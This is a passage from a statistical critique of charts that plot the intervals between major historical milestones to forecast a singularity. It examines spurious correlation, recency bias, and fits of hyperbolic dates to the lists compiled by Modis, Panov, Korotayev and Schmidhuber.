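Statisticians have warned about graphs of this kind for more than a century. In 1897 Karl Pearson showed that two ratios can correlate merely because they have the same denominator, which he called "spurious correlation". Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of someone who measures three bones in a set of skeletons, groups the measurements in threes at random, and divides the first two numbers in each group by the third. The two ratios will be correlated even though the bones in each group are unrelated. If all three measurements are equally variable relative to their averages, the correlation is about 0.5.

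Plotting a difference against one of the numbers used to calculate it can also produce a spurious correlation. Researchers who study recovery after strokes have long argued over graphs that compare a patient's first score with the later improvement, because the improvement is calculated from the first score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard demonstration, in which plotting X against Y − X for two unrelated random variables, X and Y, gives a correlation of about −0.71. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* lists x − y plotted against x among the correlations that most authors regard as spurious or at least problematic. Kurzweil's graph has this form because he plots the age of one milestone minus the age of the next against the age of the first.

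Kenney (1982), in *Beware of spurious self‐correlations!*, found that a shared term produces the strongest spurious correlation when it varies much more than the terms that are not shared. He gave examples in which random numbers produce a perfect correlation, and he noted that log-log plots strengthen the effect. On the canonical list, the shared term is log T and the other term is the logarithm of the ratio in the table. Log T has about thirty times the spread of the other term, so the graph is close to the worst case.

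The same problem has caused confusion in biology, where evolutionary rates often seem to rise towards the present or when measured over shorter periods. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) traces the pattern to random errors in the data. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so if the amount contains an error that does not depend on time, plotting the rate against time produces a hyperbola. Randomising the amounts of change produced the same kind of curve. The milestone rate is even simpler, because its numerator is always one milestone and all of its variation comes from the dates.

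Some statisticians think people take these warnings too far. Brett's (2004) review of the problem's history mentions Prairie and Bird, who argued in 1989 that ecologists had exaggerated the problem. A correlation between quantities that share a term can still be meaningful, but zero is the wrong benchmark for it. A high R-squared is informative only when compared with the R-squared that random dates would give.

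### A comparison with random dates

Dates scattered at random on a logarithmic timescale also lie close to a straight line when plotted on Kurzweil's axes. With 27 dates over nine powers of ten, each equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval, the R-squared is about 0.97.

R-squared can be estimated from the equation for log(interval), which has two terms. The first, log T, is spread evenly over nine units, so its variance is 9²/12, or 6.75. The second, log(1 − 1/r), reflects the random gaps between neighbouring dates and has a variance of about 0.21. The line accounts for the first term, so R-squared is roughly 6.75/(6.75 + 0.21), or 0.97.

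Korotayev reports an R² of 0.9989 for the canonical milestones, compared with 0.97 for random dates, which reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 3 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A typical random date is off the line by a factor of almost three, and a typical canonical milestone by a factor of about 1.2. The canonical milestones are far too evenly spaced for a random log-uniform scatter. Each is at least 1.5 times as old as the next, and the chance that 27 random dates would all be that far apart is below one in a million.

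Something therefore kept the milestones apart, and Modis's procedure of taking one date from each widening bucket would have that effect. Picking one random date from each bucket gives an R-squared of about 0.995. Restricting the dates to the middle half of each bucket, where averages of clusters tend to fall, raises it to about 0.9995. The R-squared for the canonical list falls between these two values.

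The buckets cannot be the whole explanation, because Panov used none and his list fits a straight line just as well, with an R-squared of 0.9991. But he took his historical periods from scholars who already believed that such periods shorten regularly. A compiler who merges neighbouring events into one "revolution" and then looks for the next creates much the same regular spacing by hand. A proponent could reply that real revolutions are also spaced out, since each has to finish before another can begin. Either account could produce a high R-squared, so it cannot count as evidence for a law of history.

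### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil on extending the line

The best-known dispute about the graph began with a joke by the blogger Kevin Drum in 2005. Drum agreed with much of Kurzweil's book, but complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore already be imminent, and asked what had happened to it.

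The charge of cheating is a little unfair, since the last milestone on a list has no later one to measure an interval to, and so can't be plotted. Drum could have concluded more from his extension. If the interval is always about half of T, the predicted gap between inventions depends on where one stops drawing. Stopping a month ago gives a gap of a week or two, stopping yesterday gives about half a day, and stopping an hour ago gives half an hour.

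Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot extrapolate a line on a log-log plot, because a logarithmic time axis cannot extend into the future. He said the plot was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecast needs a linear time axis, with only the other quantity on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the forecaster must first check that the trend will not reach a limit.

In 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that such a plot puts the singularity at "now" no matter when someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin, who actually died in 1790, had made the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Kelly added that ordinary axes do not help, because an exponential curve looks nearly vertical wherever the drawing ends. In a set of graphs by Philip Winston, each time the curve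 is extended by ten years, the part that used to look vertical flattens out and a new steep section appears at the end.

Some of Kelly's mathematics is wrong. He writes that a log-log graph turns exponential growth into a straight line, but that takes a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis. A straight line on Kurzweil's axes corresponds to a hyperbola. Kelly is right about the graph all the same. Its horizontal axis counts years back from the person drawing it, and on a line with a slope of 1 the interval shrinks to nothing as that count approaches zero. The graph therefore assumes the date towards which everything converges. (An equation that leaves the final date free is a different matter.)

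The Franklin example can be tested by removing every canonical milestone after 1800 and counting the remaining ages back from that year. The R-squared is still about 0.998. This does not fully reproduce Franklin's position, because Modis and his sources chose the events two centuries later. *A Cute Gimmick* comes closer with a list that someone might have written in 1906: the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The intervals are 250, 100, 30, 40 and 18 years. Four of the five are between 50 and 60 per cent of T, like most of the canonical ones. The post remarks that humanity seemed about to transcend biology around 1945.

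Something similar has happened since 2000. In the table above, the milestone of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy has an unusually high ratio, 0.90, because the next milestone came just before the present. Counted from 2026, its ratio falls to 0.59, well within the normal range. The Internet had no point in 2000 but has one now, because Modis's latest list adds artificial intelligence in 2023. Its ratio is 28 years divided by 31, or 0.90, the same as the DNA milestone's ratio in the table.

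Kurzweil (2006) answered Kelly that May in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the graphs were meant only to show past acceleration. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He agreed that the singularity was not a discrete event, but insisted that smooth growth can still transform the world once the numbers are large enough. Few people cared when the early Internet doubled from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, but everyone noticed when it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, although the curve looked the same.

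This reply protects the forecast by separating it from the chart. If no one may extend the line, the graph called "Countdown to Singularity" cannot support the forecast, which has to rest on other data, such as Kurzweil's figures for computing power. He is right that a logarithmic time axis stops short of the present, but Drum had extended the line only to the previous month, which is well within the range of such an axis. Saying that log-log plots may not be extended does not explain why a rule would hold from the first cells until thirty years ago and fail for every later date. A better defence would be that people need decades to recognise a milestone, but then the recent end of the line would depend on recognition.

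The milestones also fail Kurzweil's own condition for extending a trend into a forecast, which is that the points form a straight line when the time axis is linear and the vertical axis is logarithmic. The interval between milestones falls by about one power of ten over the first nine billion years after the Milky Way formed, and by about seven more over the last billion. Korotayev fitted both types of curve to the canonical dates and found that the exponential fitted badly. Kurzweil took a trend that meets his condition from another chart, which shows how long the telephone, television and mobile phones took to reach mass use. That chart covers a much shorter period and has no bearing on whether biology and technology follow one rule.

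Modis later tested his own exponential curve. He calculated that it implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he judged that none had appeared.

### History or the list maker

The line still reflects a real pattern in the dates. If a list had one event every 400 million years, the interval would be the same at every age and the points would form a horizontal row. Random dates spread evenly over ordinary time would not form a rising line either, since their intervals would be about as long near the present as in the distant past. Dates with log-uniform spacing do produce a rising line, and the graph is good evidence that the milestones on these lists are spaced that way.

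Evenly spaced events form a flat row on Kurzweil's axes, as parts of Carl Sagan's list show. The entries one day apart on his Cosmic Calendar form one such row, from 620 million to 82 million years ago, and those one second apart form another. The list as a whole still slopes downward like the others, because its few dozen events have to span all the time from the Big Bang to the space age.

The straight line could result from real acceleration or from how the compiler chose the milestones. If major events arrived at a rate that rose in proportion to 1/T, an honest compiler would find them log-uniformly spaced. But the points would be in the same places if events arrived steadily and the compiler chose three from the last tenfold stretch of time, three from the one before, and so on. People who agree on every date could therefore still disagree about whether history accelerated.

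De Vries proposed an explanation of each kind within two weeks. In *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), he plotted the milestone rate against world population for the last two thousand years and found that the two had risen together. He reasoned that more people have more ideas, so the acceleration could be real without any cumulative growth of complexity. If so, it should weaken as population growth slows. But population could not explain the billions of years before there were people, and for those he suspected that list makers find fewer things interesting the further back they look. His second post worked this suspicion out algebraically. In it he guessed that population was still the main driver in the historical period, but he had not tested this and doubted that such sparse and arbitrary data would be worth the effort.

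## Recency bias and the thinning of the record

A list of major events can become crowded near the present even if such events occur at a steady rate. One possible reason, which de Vries suspected, is that list makers are less interested in older events. Old records also decay, so several events blur into one or vanish, and list makers tend to choose the events that led to themselves.

### Three ways to crowd a list

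Panov's Russian list illustrates recency bias, the tendency to count recent events as major more readily than comparable old ones. Its last entry is the upheavals of 1991, which had happened only fourteen years before he published the list in 2005. They may deserve their place, but nobody could know then how important they would look after 1,500 years, which is about how long ago another of his entries, the beginning of the Middle Ages, took place.

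Panov's English list has no entry between the origin of life, four billion years ago, and the oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion years ago. This is the widest gap on the list, and the decay of the record probably explains part of it. Few rocks of that age survive, and the microbes of the time had no shells or bones to leave in them. Their chemistry could have changed in a way as important as the invention of agriculture without leaving a trace that anyone can date.

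The events in Modis's canonical list follow the authors' own line of descent, from the first mammals to the first primates and then to the first orangutan, which is included because it is related to humans. A historian of ants would follow a different branch and list different dates. Following the human line crowds events toward the present because the subject narrows from all life to mammals, apes, humans, farmers and industrial societies. Each group is younger than the one before, and the author knows more about it.

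Recency bias should weaken as an event ages, and new discoveries can fill gaps in the record. A compiler who looks only for his own ancestors and their inventions would produce a crowded list even with a perfect record.

### Schmidhuber's list

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber published a list of events with an exact rule for the intervals between them, and explained in the same paper why readers should distrust it. He had begun with the history of computing in *The New AI*. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage conceived the program-controlled computer about two centuries later, Kurt Gödel and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing about a century after that, and the World Wide Web came another half-century later, in 1990. If the intervals kept halving, the next upheaval was due in 2015 and the rest would converge by about 2040. Schmidhuber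 called this extrapolation a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking".

The halving depends on Schmidhuber's omission of the transistor. He classed the move from relays to tubes to transistors as predictable progress, whereas Modis counted the transistor among the greatest milestones of all time. If it is included, the gap after Zuse's 1941 machine shrinks to about seven years, and the next gap, to the Web, is over forty.

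Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) extended the pattern to the last 40,000 years. He took 2040 as the final date, which he called Omega, and counted back from it in human lifetimes of 80 years. Each entry lies half as far from Omega as the one before.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Year | Main events in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
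| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3080 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Empire from Korea to Germany, guns, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
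| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |

Further entries would fall in 2020, 2030, 2035 and so on.

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". For the entry at 1400, 10 per cent of the time to Omega is 64 years, so the range is 1336 to 1464. The Reformation (begun in 1517) and the Mongols' arrival at the borders of Germany (1241) both fall well outside that range. The entries work more like Modis's widening buckets. On a scale of halvings, anything between about 1135 and 1590 is closer to 1400 than to the neighbouring dates, so almost any major event can be matched to an entry.

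*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a version published a year later, confirms this. Schmidhuber added the end of the Cold War to the entry for 2000 and nuclear deterrence to the one for 1960. In the entry for 1720, steam engines now prepare the industrial revolution instead of starting it. The dates stayed the same because the formula supplies them and the events are matched to them. A date without a matching event would count against the pattern, but world history has enough events to match almost any date.

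The entry for 2000 also shows how authors choose events that lead to themselves. Marcus Hutter developed the theory of universal AI on one of Schmidhuber's research grants, and Schmidhuber himself asks in the entry whether people in the future will consider it a milestone. He also discloses that he was born in 1963, should not expect to live long past 2040, and would very much like to see Omega. He warns that this may lead him to notice patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others.

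### The memory rule

Schmidhuber then suggests that the whole pattern might come from how people store the past. Individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that get longer the further back they lie. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second stretch is twice as long.

Under this rule, the space for one year of history is inversely proportional to its age, T. If the space per year is k/T, the stretch from T to 2T gets

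∫ (k/T) dT = k·ln 2 ≈ 0.69k,

whatever the value of T. If every milestone needs the same space, each doubling of age holds the same number of milestones. This is the spacing that de Vries showed to produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

Schmidhuber adds a variant in which all events older than n years together get memory in proportion to 1/n. This thins out the past much faster than the equal-space rule, though he considers the two similar. The stretch from T to 2T gets a share proportional to 1/T − 1/(2T) = 1/(2T), which halves with every doubling of age. A list made this way would contain almost only recent events. The published lists don't, so of the two rules, only the equal-space rule can account for them.

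Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on Western printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. Because the gaps halve, the historian predicts that history will converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suspects that such a person would also have listed events that seemed momentous then but that most people have since forgotten.

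The example weakens Kurzweil's defence that fifteen lists by different people show the same trend. As Schmidhuber points out, Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. Using many lists reduces the influence of personal taste but cannot remove a bias that everyone alive today shares.

### Modis's concession

Modis concedes much of this. In a contribution to a 2012 book on the singularity, he asked whether there might be no acceleration at all. He recalls that he got the passage printed "despite the vehement objections of the editor", and he repeated it in full in his 2025 article. He writes that fewer important events stand out in collective memory the further back one looks, and that this "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". The same effect would make a singularity seem near at any time, including von Neumann's day and ours.

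The thought came from a conversation in which a woman told Modis that he should have listed Facebook because she considered it just as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or the Internet was.

He defends his list by arguing that if only a handful of the most important milestones are chosen from 700,000 years, they are likely to remain important. This answers the worry that people forget great events, but not the worry that they overrate new ones. His own selections also did not all last, since two of the human milestones on his 2002 list are missing from the 2025 list.

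His other defence is that the fitted curve depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten an event of the highest rank. He also thinks it unlikely that recent milestones remain unrecognised, because people saw the importance of the Internet and AI at once. The first argument protects his forecast but weakens his broader claim, since a curve that depends mainly on six centuries is little evidence for a rule reaching back to the first cells. The second does little to answer the suspicion of recency bias, because people who overrate new things would also see them as important at once.

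### How attention fades

Researchers have measured how quickly people lose interest in things, so it is possible to check whether forgetting follows the memory rule. Under that rule, attention to an event of age T is proportional to 1/T. An event ten times as old should get a tenth of the attention per year, at every age.

The usual theory distinguishes communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, from cultural memory, which rests on records. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes an earlier model that applied to citations of papers and patents and to online attention to songs, films and biographies. It adds together two exponentials,

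C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt),

one for a fast decline and one for a slow decline. Over long periods this falls far too steeply. Suppose that the slow part halves every 30 years. After 300 years about a thousandth of it is left, and after 3,000 years about 10⁻³⁰. The memory rule allows only a tenfold drop between those two ages. An exponential extended to antiquity would leave no Greeks on anyone's list.

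Citations of scientific papers raise the same difficulty. "Attention Decay in Science", whose summary Gary Price (2015) reproduces in *New Research Article*, found that in most cases an exponential fits the decline in citations better than a power law (a curve proportional to a fixed power of T, such as 1/T). It also found that papers are forgotten faster than they used to be, but that the rate hardly changes if one measures time by the number of papers published. New work apparently pushes out old work. If milestones compete in the same way, recency bias and real acceleration are hard to separate, because a growing output of new events would itself shorten memories.

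*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged 2,362 series of mentions of public figures over the 400 days after their deaths and described the result as a falling power law plus a constant. The exponent was 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter, while the memory rule requires an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 1.34, each tenfold stretch of time gets less than half as much space as the next more recent one. A list with three entries for the latest stretch would have one or two for the stretch before it and probably none for the one before that. The constant, which represents cultural memory, has the opposite effect. The study treats it as steady over the 400 days, and steady attention would give the longer, older stretches more space.

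So none of the measured curves alone has the shape the argument needs. A mixture might come closer, because the sum of many exponentials can approximate 1/T over a wide range, and conversations may fade within weeks, songs within years and books over centuries. But extending any of these curves to billions of years is guesswork, since nobody has measured such a mixture over more than a few decades and, according to the 2022 paper, the yearly model does not even apply to day-to-day changes.

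Literal forgetting also can't explain why the older part of the lists is sparse. No society remembered the Cambrian explosion. Geologists discovered it within the last two centuries, and compilers learned of it from the same modern books that cover the steam engine. For events before writing, the thinning must come from gaps in the physical record, from the compilers' choices, or from major events actually being rarer.

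### How reference works divide the centuries

Dividing a reference work's space among the centuries is closer to what a list maker does. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) covers the articles on the history of all 193 United Nations member states, and the articles they link to, in 30 language editions. It counts about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016 in 773,121 articles. Depending on the edition, 60 to 80 per cent of the mentions were of years since 1800, and very few were of years before 1500.

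These figures agree well with the memory rule. If mentions declined in proportion to 1/T, the years since 1800 would account for between 66 and 78 per cent of them, depending on whether the count starts ten years or one year before the data were collected. An even spread would put 21 per cent of mentions in those years. However, an exponential decline with a half-life of about 125 years would put 70 per cent there, so the share since 1800 is not enough to identify the curve.

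Samoilenko and colleagues call the pattern a recency bias, but they attribute part of it to how young many of today's states are. Writers can also date a recent battle to the year but may place an old one only in "the twelfth century", which a search for four-digit numbers would miss. And more may actually have happened after 1800, when there were far more people. Measuring the bias would require knowing how much space recent centuries deserve, which is itself in dispute.

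Comparing different compilations of the same past avoids the problem. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, describes a comparison which found that other databases built from Wikipedia lean even more towards people born recently than Wikidata does. All these databases cover the same past, so at least part of the difference must come from how people select entries. The researchers who made the comparison thought that Wikidata's tilt might reflect what its users want to know.

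### Gaps in the geological record

Geologists have studied the thinning of records for decades because sediment does not accumulate evenly. In 1981 Peter Sadler showed that a sedimentary record looks less complete when geologists divide it into shorter intervals of time. A cliff may contain some rock from every million years but none from most centuries, because the sea deposited mud in bursts and erosion removed much of it.

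In *From eons to epochs* (2025), Lovejoy, Spiridonov and colleagues applied this idea to the boundaries between named units of geological time. They analysed two worldwide sets of boundaries and four based on particular groups of fossils, all from the last 541 million years. If time is divided into slots of length L, the fraction of slots containing a boundary falls as a power of L as the slots get shorter. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, shortening the slots from a million years to a thousand would halve the fraction.

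They also found that a longer record tends to contain longer gaps between boundaries. Long gaps are much more common than a bell curve would allow. The chance of a gap longer than τ falls roughly as τ^(−3.3), so gaps twice as long are about ten times rarer but never practically impossible. A wide gap in a list that covers four billion years therefore needs no special explanation.

The official geological time scale has 103 boundaries in this period, or 0.19 per million years. Six of them fall in the most recent million years, about thirty times the average rate. Geologists probably draw more boundaries there because they can distinguish events a few thousand years apart in young sediments and have more reason to do so. A real thirtyfold increase in events just before geologists began studying them would be an unlikely coincidence.

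Before that last million years, the boundaries do not follow the pattern of the milestone lists. If the other 97 had log-uniform spacing, about 35 of them would lie between one and ten million years ago, but the scale has five. Lovejoy and colleagues found that rises and falls in the density of boundaries tend to cancel out over long periods, unlike in a steadily accelerating series. Most of the crowding therefore disappears when specialists apply a fairly consistent standard to half a billion years. A proponent can object that these boundaries mark upheavals among species, which need not become more frequent as complexity grows.

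Further back, geologists have divided the Proterozoic, which ended 541 million years ago, only into periods of tens of millions of years or more, and the Archean before it only into eras. Lovejoy and colleagues expect finer divisions as research advances. They note that erosion alone should make completeness fall exponentially with age, but they did not measure the loss in these older records. Its size is therefore unknown for the billions of years in which the milestone lists have their widest gaps.

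### Rates that depend on the measuring interval

In evolutionary biology, researchers can measure the amount of change as well as the time it took. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared rates of change in body form from laboratory experiments, recent colonisations and fossils. He found that rates measured over shorter intervals were higher. A naive reader would conclude that evolution has been much faster in recent times than in the deep past.

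The way rates are calculated produces the same impression. Biologists express rates of evolution in darwins, where one darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years. If a species' teeth become 10 per cent larger in ten years, the rate is about 9,500 darwins. If the same increase takes a million years, the rate is about 0.1. When the measured changes are all of similar size, their rates fall in inverse proportion to the time interval, whether evolution is speeding up or slowing down.

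Gingerich recognised this problem and argued that researchers must adjust rates for the length of the interval before comparing them. Stephen Jay Gould replied in 1984 that the smooth curve was a psychological and mathematical artefact. The psychological part comes from what people choose to measure. They overlook very small changes and seldom treat a completely transformed animal as a changed version of its ancestor, so the changes that enter the data tend to be of moderate size. People who compile lists of milestones are similarly selective, counting only "major" events and treating each as one unit.

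Later work supports the warning but does not settle the cause. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 rates of cultural change with 503 biological ones. The cultural average is higher, at 4,709 darwins against 3,187, but according to the study, intervals of different length complicate the comparison. A long interval averages over fast periods, slow periods and reversals, so it gives a lower rate even without any error. According to *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, change within species often does not depend on the time span, which makes conventional rates meaningless in such cases.

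The pattern also occurs in genes, where researchers do not have to choose an anatomical trait, such as a tooth, to measure. *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates* describes it in viruses, bacteria and many animals. According to the paper, the causes are still unclear but may include natural selection, changes in the organisms' biology and faulty methods. O'Meara and Beaulieu favored error as the explanation, which would mean that biologists do not need a new theory to connect short-term and long-term evolution.

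Biologists can avoid this problem by comparing changes over equal intervals. Doing the same for history would require a measure of how much changed in each century, so that the fifteenth, say, could be compared with the twentieth. Modis's method cannot provide one, because it calculates the amount of change from the dates.

### Changes that no list maker chose

Proponents can reply that some recent changes are enormous by measures that do not require choosing milestones. World population grew from 1.6 billion to 6 billion in the twentieth century, and Schmidhuber estimated that computers were becoming about a thousand times faster per euro every decade. Biased memory of past events cannot explain either figure.

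This reply counters the claim that nothing has accelerated, but it gives less support to the idea that the acceleration follows a single rule. Computing speeds cover less than a century and reliable population figures cover a few, while the lists extend over billions of years. Population growth has also stopped accelerating. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the world total since 1950 and found that growth peaked in 1997. Counts of fossil species reach much further back, but they are also biased towards recent times.

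### A test with older lists

The two explanations make different predictions about lists of milestones compiled in the past. Korotayev's equation, with a constant of about 2 and a final date around 2029, implies that milestones came about 265 years apart in 1500, 115 years apart in 1800 and 65 years apart in 1900. If the acceleration is real and people judge events fairly, lists compiled at those dates should end with gaps of roughly those lengths. If people compress the past as Schmidhuber suggests, the entries in each list should crowd towards the compiler's own time, with final gaps of a few decades or less, and later compilers should have merged or dropped most of those last entries. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* makes this second prediction. It supposes that someone in 1600 would have found as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as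 people now find in the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler reduces them to "the Reformation".

Nobody in the debate seems to have collected such lists. Modern authors made up the compiler of 1600, Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 and the list of inventions for 1906, and they knew which result they wanted. Real sources exist, including universal chronicles and successive editions of the same encyclopaedia. They could be used to test only the last few thousand years, because compilers before the nineteenth century knew almost nothing of geological time. A fair test would also need rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as a major event in a chronicle full of kings and battles.

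Henry Adams's calculation of 1909 comes closest to a real case. In it, a mechanical phase of 300 years is followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and then one of about four, which ends in 1921. The phases shrink towards his own time, as the memory rule predicts, but Adams was looking for acceleration and derived the last two lengths from a formula.

Modis's lists of 2002 and 2025 allow a small test over 23 years. The newest milestone was seven years old when he published the first list and two years old when he published the second, so the end of the list moved along with the present. His exponential curve predicted three new milestones by 2018, and he added only one, dated 2023. This is roughly what the memory rule predicts, but a real slowdown of the kind Modis forecast would look the same.

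## Dates for a singularity calculated from the lists

Kurzweil's log-log plot measures every age back from the present, which makes the present its final date by assumption. Fitting a hyperbola with a free final date avoids this. Several authors have used the intervals between milestones to calculate when such a curve would become infinite, and most of the dates they found have already passed.

### How to fit a date

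The first step is to convert each interval between milestones into a rate. The canonical list dates the industrial revolution to 1775 and modern physics to 1900, so the rate is one milestone per 125 years, or 0.008 per year. Korotayev assigns this rate to 1775, the start of the interval. The whole list yields 26 rates, from one milestone per six billion years, starting at the formation of the Milky Way, to one per 45 years, starting in 1950.

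The equation to fit is

rate = C/(t* − t)^β,

where β is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives

log(rate) = log C − β·log(t* − t).

For any chosen t* this is a straight line, and ordinary regression finds the C and β that fit best. Nobody knows t* in advance, so the analyst tries a date, say 2010, counts the years from each milestone to 2010, fits the line and notes the R-squared. The analyst then repeats this for 2011, 2012 and so on, and keeps the date with the highest R-squared.

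The table gives the results for both lists of milestones, together with an older result for world population.

| Data | t* | C | Exponent | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's canonical milestones | 2029 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov's biospheric revolutions | 2027 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 0.9991 |
| World population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 | (other units) | 0.99 | – |

An exponential curve fits the canonical milestones far worse, with an R-squared of 0.2755 in Korotayev's (2025) *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

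### The argument from independence

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists and many complaints about how Modis and Panov had described, selected and dated the milestones. He changed his mind when he found that the same equation describes both lists almost perfectly, with similar values for all three constants. Modis and Panov had worked without knowledge of each other, from different books, and had chosen rather different events. Neither had used this equation, so neither could have adjusted his dates to suit it. Korotayev concludes that they had detected the same real acceleration.

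A third case, world population, does not require anyone to choose milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of the same form to estimates of world population since AD 1. Their exponent was also close to 1, and their singularity date was in November 2026. Korotayev takes the three results as evidence of "sufficiently rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities" that have operated for billions of years.

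Two of the three matching constants, the exponent and C, can be explained without such a law, which leaves only the date to explain. Any short list that runs from the first life to the computer will have an exponent near 1, and C depends mainly on how many milestones the compiler put into each tenfold stretch of time.

The dates match largely because the lists end similarly. Both have a milestone in 1950. Modis's list then ends with the Internet in 1995 and Panov's with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, so the last intervals are 45 and 41 years. Two people compiling lists around 2000 will probably both look for their latest milestone in the 1990s, whatever sources they use. Two independent lists compiled in 1906 might also have agreed, but on a much earlier date.

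Panov's own calculation shows how much depends on the method. He assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α, so that revolution number n falls at

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ,

where T is the whole period, about four billion years. He found an α of 2.67 and a final date of 2004. The same twenty dates thus point to 2004 by his method and to 2027 by Korotayev's.

The population figures are independent of the lists, so they are the best part of the argument, but they measure a different quantity. In von Foerster's equation the population itself becomes infinite, while in the milestone equation the rate becomes infinite and the number of milestones grows much more slowly, as A − C·ln(t* − t), where A is a constant. With C at 2.054, only nine or ten milestones would arrive between a century before t* and a year before it. Anyone who treats the two curves as one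 law has to explain why the milestone rate should be proportional to population. The mathematician Alexey Fomin has proposed such a link.

The match between 2027 and 2029 is also less striking because similar fits have given a different date. Korotayev mentions in his notes that in 1976 Rein Taagepera found a singularity in 2005 for world economic output, and that Korotayev's own group later obtained the same year from newer data. He attributes much of the agreement between 2027 and 2029 to coincidence and advises readers not to take it too seriously.

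### How the last few intervals fix the date

If the exponent is 1, the equation can be rearranged as

t* = t + C × interval.

Every interval then gives its own estimate of the final date. The table uses Korotayev's C of 2.054.

| Interval on the canonical list | Length in years | Implied t* |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing to Greek democracy | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Greek democracy to the fall of Rome | 997 | 1611 |
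| Fall of Rome to the Renaissance | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance to the industrial revolution | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics to DNA and the transistor | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 | 2042 |

Older intervals give more erratic estimates. The one after the invention of agriculture gives the year 3515. An error of 10 per cent in that interval would move its estimate by about 1,250 years, while the same error in the last interval would move the estimate by nine years. Once C and the exponent are set, the last two intervals therefore carry more than nine-tenths of the regression's weight in choosing t*. The earlier intervals, which span billions of years, help to determine C and the exponent but add almost no information about the date.

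The high R-squared makes the calculated date look more precise than it is. Moving t* from 2029 to 2060 lowers the R-squared only from 0.9989 to 0.9988, and at 2005 it is still 0.9987. Even if one accepts every milestone and every date, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the canonical list runs from about 2002 to about 2074. Modis himself objects to R-squared as a mark of quality, and points out in his review of Kurzweil's book that a steep line and a nearly flat one can have a perfect correlation with each other.

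Refitting the lists with an entry added or removed shows how much the date can change. Korotayev estimates the exponent by regression but rounds it to 1 in his simplified equation, so the table gives both versions.

| List | t* with free exponent | t* with exponent fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical list, complete | 2029 | about 2027 |
| Canonical list, ending in 1800 | about 2130 | about 2080 |
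| Canonical list, ending in 1500 | about 2205 | about 2070 |
| Canonical list, with AI added in 2023 | about 2047 | about 2043 |
| Panov's list, complete | 2027 | about 2019 |
| Panov's list, without 1991 | about 2057 | about 2025 |

Removing the upheavals of 1991 from Panov's list moves its date by thirty years. Stopping the canonical list in 1500 moves its date by almost two centuries, or by about forty years if the exponent is fixed. Ending the list earlier also increases the uncertainty. With a fixed exponent, the standard error is about 13 years for the complete list, 120 for the list that ends in 1800 and 280 for the one that ends in 1500. A scholar in 1500 with this list could have said only that the singularity might come sometime in the next thousand years or so.

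The shortened lists point to dates after 2000, although they contain no modern milestones. This gives proponents some support, since Kevin Kelly's argument about Kurzweil's graph might lead one to expect dates such as 1500 or 1800. But people looking back from about 2000 chose the earlier milestones too, and Modis's buckets get wider the further back they go from that year. If each milestone is roughly twice as old as the next when counted from 2000, any part of the list will point to a date near 2000, whether or not history accelerated.

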